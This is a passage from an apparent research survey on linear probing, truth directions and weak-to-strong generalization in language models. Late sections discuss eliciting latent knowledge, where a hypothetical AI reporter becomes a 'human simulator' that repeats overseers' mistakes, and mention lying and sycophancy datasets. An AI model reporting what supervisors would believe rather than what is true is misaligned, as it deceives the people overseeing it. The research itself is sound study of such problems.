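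Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle and the student's features are the two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. The weighted sum that points towards Wednesday equals 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Wednesday. A straight line can also separate the weekend, or any other run of neighbouring days, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday because other days lie between them on the circle.

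Classifying "is it Wednesday?" perfectly with a threshold on a linear probe does not mean that ε is small, as was also true of "both coins show +1". The best linear head trained on squared error explains only a third of the variance in "is it Wednesday?".

Arithmetic on days is harder. Suppose we ask which day comes b days after day a, where a and b are chosen independently, with each day equally likely for a and each number from 1 to 7 equally likely for b. Neither a nor b alone helps predict the answer. The answer is therefore uncorrelated with any sum of a function of a and a function of b, just as the product uz is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of u and z. If the features describe the day and the number separately, the best linear fit to the answer explains none of its variation.

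A language model can do this arithmetic in its later layers and then store the answer in a form that a linear head can read. To test whether the model uses the circles, Engels and colleagues moved its activations from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced the rest of the layer's activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations did. But a model can have a circle and still fail at the arithmetic. GPT-2 has one for the weekdays and answered only 8 of 49 weekday problems correctly, about as many as guessing would get, while Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly.

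*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates months using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. The model has computed the sum by layer 18 of 32, but the researchers could not reliably find the circle of answers at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

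The same concept can thus be undecodable in one layer and easy to decode a few layers later. According to Lee and colleagues, proofs that training encourages linear encoding apply only to a model's final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear encoding in the middle layers. A student with a linear head on the final layer may miss a concept that was decodable in an earlier layer.

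### Onions

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that is harder still for a linear head. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers forward, to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction, whatever its position, and recorded the position in the size of the symbol's contribution. The researchers call this an onion because the network reads the symbol with the largest contribution, subtracts it, and then reads the next.

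A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose that x = u + 0.5z, where u and z are the usual coins. The four possible values are:

| x | u | z |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | +1 | +1 |

The sign of x gives u. The value of z alternates as x rises, so no single threshold can recover it, but subtracting u from x leaves 0.5z. A linear head trained on true labels for z learns 0.4x, which equals 0.4u + 0.2z. Its error is 0.8, and it gives u twice as much weight as z.

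Csordás and colleagues tested their account by editing the stored sequence. In networks with 64 features, they could almost never swap one symbol for another by changing a linear subspace, but adding the difference between the two symbols, scaled to suit the position, worked 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 features, changing a linear subspace worked every time. Small networks may use onion representations because they don't have room for the roughly 300 directions needed to give every symbol in every position its own.

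This result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about language models. The networks were small and recurrent, the task was artificial, and an onion representation only suits information that the network needs in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models could also be short of space because they encode so many concepts, but did not test any.

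### Rare facts

Language models also differ in how linearly they encode ordinary facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used a single linear map to approximate how the model computes the answer from the subject. They then used the map to edit the activations for one subject, such as Miles Davis, so that the model would name another musician's instrument, and counted how often the edit worked.

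The edits' success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. On average, the edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once these pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, these thresholds held at every stage of training that the researchers checked.

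Frequency also helps a model learn facts, and for most relations accuracy and linearity rose together. Constellations were one exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore give correct answers that no single linear map reproduces well. These maps must predict a whole answer, which is harder than a yes/no probe's task, so a head might still learn to answer a particular yes/no question about stars. The evidence is also correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered text to test whether frequency causes linearity.

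### Readouts from random features

A successful probe may say little about what the model has learned. Suppose a network receives u and z and contains one untrained unit, ReLU(u + z). The unit equals 2 when both coins show +1 and 0 otherwise, so

uz = 2·ReLU(u + z) − 1 − u − z

A linear head on u, z and this unit can decode the product perfectly, although nothing in the network has learned about products. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue more generally, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, that with enough random nonlinear features, a linear head can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input as closely as we like.

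They therefore measure the relationship in both directions. Forward R², which is what a probe measures, is the share of the variance in the true quantities that a linear readout of the features explains. Reverse R² is the share of the variance in the features that a linear function of the true quantities explains. It is low when the features mostly encode other things.

In a simulation, the true quantities were two coordinates of a point in a square. A fixed layer of random functions scrambled them, and a second network turned the result into features. The researchers trained some of these networks to output the coordinates, with or without weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights.

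| Network with 1,024 features | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |

A probe cannot distinguish these networks, but their features are organised very differently. In the network trained with weight decay, two directions carry 99.6% of the variance, and both are linear in the coordinates. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest this is because reading a quantity from a weak direction takes a large weight, so the penalty favours representing that quantity strongly.

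Real vision models fell in between. The researchers used DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels, to locate people and animals in simple drawn scenes. The pre-trained model had a forward R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18. An untrained copy had a forward R² of 0.33 and a reverse R² of 0.02 with the same penalty. Its forward R² rose to 0.66 when the researchers chose the penalty to suit each set of features, so the probe with the original penalty had missed half of what a linear head could read from the untrained features.

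The mathematical argument also applies to language models, but it does not give the number of random features that a concept would need. Positions in a drawing are simple functions of the image, whereas the state of an Othello board depends on the list of moves in a more complicated way. A linear probe on the untrained Othello model did little better than choosing among the three classes at random, so random features cannot explain the high accuracy on the trained model. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, so their values for reverse R² may not apply to them. Comparing each probe with one on an untrained copy of the same model would at least reveal which successes do not depend on training.

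### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that identify each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these tags. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

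| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tagging task minus its accuracy when each word is given a random tag. The linear and nonlinear probes did about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one could learn almost any tagging of the same words, so its success is weaker evidence that the features encode grammar. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

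*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied the same check to 25 language models. Linear probes for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, were usually more than 90% accurate, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", were also very accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and so reward pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the features as well as the probe.

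A weak supervisor's mistakes can take the same form as a control task, for example if the supervisor mislabels certain words every time they appear. Control accuracy then estimates how easily a head on the student's features could copy such mistakes. By this measure, the linear head in Hewitt and Liang's experiment could copy many of them, and the nonlinear head could copy nearly all.

### Linear and nonlinear probes compared

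If a concept is encoded nonlinearly, a nonlinear probe should be able to beat a linear one. In several recent comparisons on language models, the difference was small. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed models for common misconceptions and for the concepts behind test questions. On the misconceptions, the nonlinear probe scored lower than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the concepts, where the dataset had 15,384 examples, it scored higher in all 12, but by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *MedProb* (2026), which covers medical questions about images, a nonlinear probe raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% for one model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% for another. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions.

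If a nonlinear probe outperformed a linear one, that would not prove that the encoding is nonlinear. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe for the colour of objects that had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time in six models. The same probe scored 88–99% on a control task with random labels. Without that control, the researchers would have concluded that all six models encoded colour in a form the probe could read.

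A linear probe and a nonlinear probe can be equally accurate even when the encoding is not linear. If both are highly accurate, a linear readout is good enough, but if both do badly, the model may still encode the concept in a form that neither can read. In the recurrent networks with 64 features, linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes both failed to recover the stored sequence, while a probe designed to remove one symbol at a time recovered it almost perfectly.

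### What the guarantees need

The projection theorem requires only that a linear readout exists. For both this theorem and the bound that guarantees a gain when the misfit exceeds 4ε, it doesn't matter whether pre-training produced the readout or a wide random layer happened to contain it. A probe's mean squared error on new examples is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on ε, because no linear head on the same features can do better than ε. A successful probe therefore gives a usable limit on ε even if it succeeded only because the layer is wide.

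A failed probe is less informative than a successful one, because too few labels or an unsuitable penalty can make a probe fail even when the concept is linearly decodable. Features rich enough to make readouts easy to learn also let the student copy more of its supervisor's errors.

Probe accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the features express the concept, which matters when training uses a penalty, stops early or has too few labels. In the earlier ridge example, where the supervisor's labels were u + 0.5z, a probe would decode the target u perfectly from all three students.

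| Student's features | Forward R² for u | Reverse R² for u | Error with ridge penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and 0.1z | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| u and z | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.1u and z | 1 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

Reverse R² predicts which student does best in this example, but it is not reliable in general. Suppose we give the best student a third feature, 10t, where t is a coin flip unrelated to the truth and the labels. The reverse R² for u falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, but with unlimited labels the student's error is still 0.01 because the head learns to ignore t. A low reverse R² is harmless if the features express the supervisor's errors more weakly than they express the truth.

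The strength of a concept can also change while a model works through a problem. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a language model evaluate nested logical expressions one step at a time. They measured how few random dimensions they could keep and still separate true results from false ones with a linear boundary. A step's results became much easier to separate just before the model wrote them down, and then the separation faded. It returned, less strongly, when a later step used the result. Linear probes stayed accurate long after the separation faded. Two students could therefore have equally accurate probes but learn differently from the same noisy labels if their features come from different points in the text. Nobody has yet tested this with weak supervision.

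## Do language models represent truth linearly?

When a supervisor labels statements as true or false, the student should learn the concept of truth. A truth direction is a direction in feature space that separates true statements from false ones, and a student that has one can learn truth with a linear head. Researchers have found truth directions in many language models, most reliably for short statements of fact. But the guarantees also require a single weighted sum of the features to decode truth for every kind of input in the task, with a small error ε.

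### The Geometry of Truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They wrote simple sentences that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They made separate datasets for the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers, so that they could train a probe on one topic and test it on another.

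Their mass-mean probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, then scores a new statement by its position along the resulting direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

A probe could separate true sentences from false ones without detecting truth if the model assigned higher probability to true sentences. For the sentences about Spanish words, truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the largest model. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.89. For example, the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text, and these probes did worse than chance at identifying true sentences on some datasets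 where truth and probability conflict.

Wording does not explain the transfer either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the words of a sentence. After training on the city sentences and their negations, it correctly classified 50% of the negated Spanish sentences, the same as guessing, while the mass-mean probes scored 96% and 99% in the two larger models.

Marks and Tegmark then pushed the activations along a probe's direction while the model judged sentences about Spanish words. In the table, 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

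| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, same data | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mass-mean, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction changed the answers far more than the logistic one, although both probes classified the sentences about equally well. The direction for probable text also had a large effect. The test used only sentences for which truth and probability nearly coincide, so the interventions are weaker evidence than the transfer results for a direction specific to truth.

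### How a truth direction can arise

Although nobody trains a language model to mark statements as true or false, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a truth direction helps a model predict text, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a set of news articles, about 2% of the events that annotators could classify with certainty had not happened. Two events that had not happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

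The toy model takes sequences of four items: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, capital of Italy, Rome". Either both attributes are correct or both are random, so a model that detects whether the first is correct can predict whether the second will be. This reduces its prediction loss by up to one bit per sequence when half the sequences have random attributes, and by up to 0.08 bits when 1% do.

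The toy model has a single layer, and it detects a false attribute as follows:

1. For each subject, the layer adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts a vector for the subject itself.
2. For each attribute, it does the reverse, adding a vector for the matching subject and subtracting one for the attribute.
3. The layer averages the two results. If the attribute is correct, everything cancels. If it is wrong, four vectors remain, so the total is longer.
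4. A normalisation step, standard in language models, divides the total by its length. The total always includes a fixed component that marks the position in the sequence, and dividing by a greater length makes this component smaller.

Suppose the layer adds and subtracts each vector with strength 2. The squared length of the total is then 2 for a correct attribute and 6 for a wrong one. After normalisation, the position component is 0.71 for a correct attribute and 0.41 for a wrong one, so a linear head can separate the two with a threshold.

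Before normalisation, no linear head can do this, for the same reason that no linear boundary can classify uz. Swapping the attributes of the correct pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome gives two wrong pairs with the same total score. The network in this model turns truth from a nonlinear concept into a linear one.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model without fixing anything in advance, using 512 subjects and 1% false sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches, and then quite suddenly. When every training sequence was true, truth never became linearly decodable.

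The experiment on a real model used checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and the probe's task was to classify the statements before the last one as true or false. AUROC, the measure in the table, is the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe scores every false example above every true one.

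| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases are hard to see here because memory and decodability rose together for most of training. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to the steady supply of new facts. They also found that the truth direction in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates it. The toy model shows that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but the direction probably forms in some other way in real models.

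The evidence better supported a prediction about behaviour. Llama-3-8B was 4.55 times less likely to correctly complete a fact about the languages people speak after two false sentences than after true ones. Pushing its activations towards "true" tended to restore the correct answer. A linear probe on the same kind of fact was over 95% accurate in all the middle and late layers.

### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, objected that existing truth probes failed when sentences contained "not". They were criticising Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone did not prevent the failure. If a probe gets "Paris is in France" right and "Paris is not in France" wrong, it has learned something that only correlates with truth in its training data.

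The theory explains why negation is hard. Let a be +1 if the city and country in a sentence belong together and −1 if they don't. Let n be −1 if the sentence contains "not" and +1 otherwise. The sentence is true when the product an is +1, so truth across both kinds of sentence is a product, like uz. If the features express only a and n, a head trained on sentences without "not" learns a and gets every negated sentence wrong.

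*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found something close to this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on plain city sentences were almost perfect on such sentences, but their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 up to layer 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both, so the model appears to have computed the product by then.

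Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler concluded from layer 12, which lies in the middle of this change, that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues confirmed that the two directions each explain about a third of the variation related to truth at that layer. But the reversing direction dominates in earlier layers and fades in later ones.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a different reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, attributing the failures to weak models rather than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also probed the 8-billion-parameter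 models at layers 12 and 13, where the directions are still changing, so a later layer might have done better on the two topics that failed.

A probe can also fail on negation when truth is exactly linearly decodable. Suppose a later layer has the features 3a and p. Here a is 1 if the sentence would be true without any negation and −1 otherwise, n is 1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones, and p = an is the truth of the sentence as written. A mass-mean probe weights each feature by how much its average differs between true and false statements. On plain sentences a and p are equal, so a probe trained on them computes a score proportional to 9a + p. On negated sentences a = −p, so the score becomes −8p and every answer is wrong. If the training data contains equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a has the same average on true and false statements, and the probe uses only p. In practice,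 Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better after training on statements together with their opposites.

### Counting, arithmetic and questions

Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder by increasing the number of steps needed to check them. For example, the model has to count to check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on such sentences had an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can check without counting, scored only 0.57 on the longer lists.

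Results for arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on single operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred well to facts about cities, with an AUROC of 0.96, but one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three operations. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes and did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so the low scores could mean either that truth is encoded nonlinearly or that the models never worked out the answers. In the second case, no other kind of head on the same features could do better than a linear one.

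Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on single statements work on logical combinations and questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to sentences that joined two claims with "and", but on several topics they transferred less well to sentences that used "or". The probes also worked on exam questions and trivia.

One experiment used such a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones, and classified 67% of all answers correctly. That accuracy is useful for filtering but well below what probes achieve on sentences about cities.

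### Different kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, linear probes trained on one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others. This is the broadest evidence for a general truth direction.

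The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two datasets about lying. In one, the model had changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so Ying and colleagues concluded that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

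But the labels in the last dataset are the reverse of the truth, so a probe that detected only truth would score close to 0 on it. The jointly trained probe must therefore detect something other than plain truth, such as whether a statement is honest in its context. The transfer among the five kinds is more useful evidence for a supervisor who wants the student to learn truth.

Other studies also find that probes transfer badly between datasets that are each linearly decodable. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a test for made-up answers, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Training on several datasets at once improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models, by 42 points in one case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the truth and the answer the prompt called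 for were indistinguishable throughout the training data. The resulting probe failed elsewhere, but a probe trained on more examples from mixed contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the final layer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that small changes also matter, since truth probes depend on how closely a new statement resembles familiar text.

Poor transfer matters for weak-to-strong generalization only if the student is applied to inputs unlike those the supervisor labelled, so the relevant test is a probe trained on the whole distribution.

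### Context and cones

The direction that separates true from false also changes with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the truth directions they found with the question were almost perpendicular to those found without it. Directions learned from arithmetic also worked better on facts when the question was included.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how adding a relevant passage, such as a political fact-check, a film synopsis or a legal bill, affected the truth vectors of four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. A statement's truth vector is the difference between the activations just before a true completion and just before a false one.

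The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones, though they never lined up completely. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector furthest. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. Context also lengthened the vector in most cases. Its squared length rose by 1% to 34% in that layer, but results for the other three models were mixed.

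A linear head may still work when the angle is large, because each vector belongs to a single statement and includes much that is specific to it. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes predicted transfer poorly (R² = 0.56) because it weights all directions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Accounting for this variation raised R² to 0.98. The corrected measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it was bound to predict transfer well, but the result still shows that nearly perpendicular probes can agree.

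Adarsh and colleagues also trained probes on their statements, and logistic regression and another linear method were both more accurate than a nonlinear network. If training uses a penalty or stops early, the changes in length could affect a student model more than the angles do, because length affects how strongly the features represent truth.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether truth has more than one direction within a single model. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions such that adding any one of them would make the model answer "yes" to false statements, and removing any one would make it answer "no" to true ones. Each set defines a cone, which contains all combinations of its directions with no negative weights. To test a cone, they drew 64 random combinations from it and counted how often the model's answer changed.

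| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The medium-sized models thus have at least five separate directions that control their answers about simple facts. Truth could still be linearly decodable, because a linear head can add up any number of directions. The experiment also tested what the model uses rather than what a head can decode. Yu and colleagues say the cone does not prove that truth is nonlinear.

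### Where nonlinear probes do better

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) report the clearest advantage for nonlinear probes in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small models answer trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether that word judged the answer correctly. They used equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label.

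| Model | Best linear probe, AUROC | Nonlinear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since each probe had at least 640,000 training examples. The nonlinear probes also did better in five of six tests on other datasets. In the sixth, a mass-mean direction scored 0.67 and the nonlinear probe 0.57.

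Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures only part of the models' information about correctness. But their labels could also explain the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is then the product ct. If the features encoded c and t separately, a linear probe would score 0.5, while a nonlinear probe could compute the product. This gap would appear even if correctness were exactly linear. The linear probes did beat chance, so the models must have partly computed the product already. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on c alone would show which explanation is right.

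The gap between the two kinds of probe tends to disappear when the labels are not products. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared them in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets including TruthfulQA, and found almost identical AUROC curves across the layers.

Bhandari and colleagues also found evidence that obscure facts need more directions than familiar ones. They retrained the nonlinear probe on only the 16 directions, out of 2,304, in which Gemma's activations varied most. The probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on the original trivia, but had no significant advantage left on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. A student that uses only its strongest features might therefore learn truth for common facts but not for rare ones.

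### Is the decoding error small enough?

Studies of truth directions usually report accuracy or AUROC, whereas the guarantees depend on ε. If the probe's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false statements, and both are equally common, the best linear head has

ε = 1/(1 + z²/2)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to the AUROC.

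| AUROC | Accuracy | Decoding error ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 61% | 0.93 |
| 0.82 | 74% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.27 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 0.17 |

For yes/no labels, the bound based on the misfit can guarantee a gain only if ε is below 0.25, which under these assumptions requires an AUROC above about 0.993. Probes probably reach that for simple statements about cities, at least in the right layer of a capable model, but they fall far short for counting and multi-step arithmetic. The conversion from AUROC to ε is rough because it depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores form two tight clusters with 5% of statements in the wrong one, the AUROC is only 0.95, but ε is 0.19, which is below the threshold. Reporting the probe's squared error would make the conversion unnecessary.

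A student can still gain when ε is too large for the guarantee to hold. If a supervisor mislabelled a random 40% of the counting sentences, a student with unlimited labels would be about 74% accurate under the assumptions in the table, compared with the supervisor's 60%.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts that people can check. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, and the exam questions and common misconceptions in the other studies have answer keys. Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection, that a probe may have learned "commonly believed" or "easy to verify" instead of "true", applies to all such data. Marks and Tegmark accept that their sentences cannot distinguish these, and Bao and colleagues think that truth probes probably capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief. In the toy model, the "true" attribute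 is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training text, so a misconception repeated in most of the text would be classed as true.

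## Do models also represent what a supervisor would say?

A student that has a truth direction is still trained on its supervisor's answers, which may be wrong. Its features may also contain a supervisor-simulating direction, from which a head can predict those answers, including the wrong ones. If they do, that direction fits the training labels better than the truth direction does.

### The reporter problem

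*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor must infer that tampering will occur. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it on human answers to use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

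Training could produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has computed into an answer, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. Training favours the simulator if the labels contain a human mistake, because only the simulator reproduces it. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly, so the training loss can't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility of a tie was enough for them to look beyond training on easy questions.

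A linear head can become a human simulator only if the student's features already contain the person's conclusion, or something close to it, because the head cannot compute that conclusion itself. Full fine-tuning can add the conclusion to the features, so it does not have this limit.

### Truth and opinion in the same features

Let u be the correct answer and s the supervisor's answer, each +1 or −1, and suppose they agree on 90% of inputs. Then u predicts the supervisor's labels with a mean squared error of 0.4, and s predicts them with no error. A fully trained head on the features u and s therefore outputs s and does not improve on the supervisor, even though u is exactly linearly decodable.

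With a penalty on large weights, the result also depends on how strongly the features express each answer. The table shows what a ridge head with λ = 0.1 learns from all the supervisor's labels and what it learns from only the correct ones.

| Student's features | Trained on all labels, 10% wrong | Trained only where the supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| u and s | 0.14u + 0.81s | 0.48u + 0.48s |
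| u and 0.7s | 0.24u + 0.67s | 0.63u + 0.31s |
| u and 0.3s | 0.53u + 0.27s | 0.84u + 0.08s |

Where u and s disagree, the student's answer follows whichever has the larger coefficient. With 10% of the labels wrong, the student gives the true answer only if its features represent the supervisor's opinion less than about 0.42 times as strongly as the truth. Removing the wrong labels raises that limit to 1. At exactly 1, the two are equally strong and the student outputs 0 wherever they disagree.

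Measuring how well a head can predict the supervisor's labels requires no true labels. If a head trained on the supervisor's labels has almost no misfit on new inputs, the features contain nearly all the information needed to predict those labels. A large misfit is less informative, because random noise in the labels can produce it even when the supervisor's systematic mistakes are easy to decode.

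### Searching for truth without labels

A method that used no labels would have no supervisor to copy. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed one, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then adjusts the activations to remove the average difference between the two endings and trains a probe to minimise

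[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalises a probe for giving 50% to both. The hope was that few features of a language model other than truth would meet these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no function of the question meets them. For example, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever a person called Alice would answer "yes", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 whenever she would answer "no". Both terms are then zero, however often Alice is wrong. The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that it is linear in the features or that training would find it.

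In one experiment on what training does find, they randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to film review prompts given to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression trained on true labels still predicted sentiment well, so sentiment remained linearly decodable.

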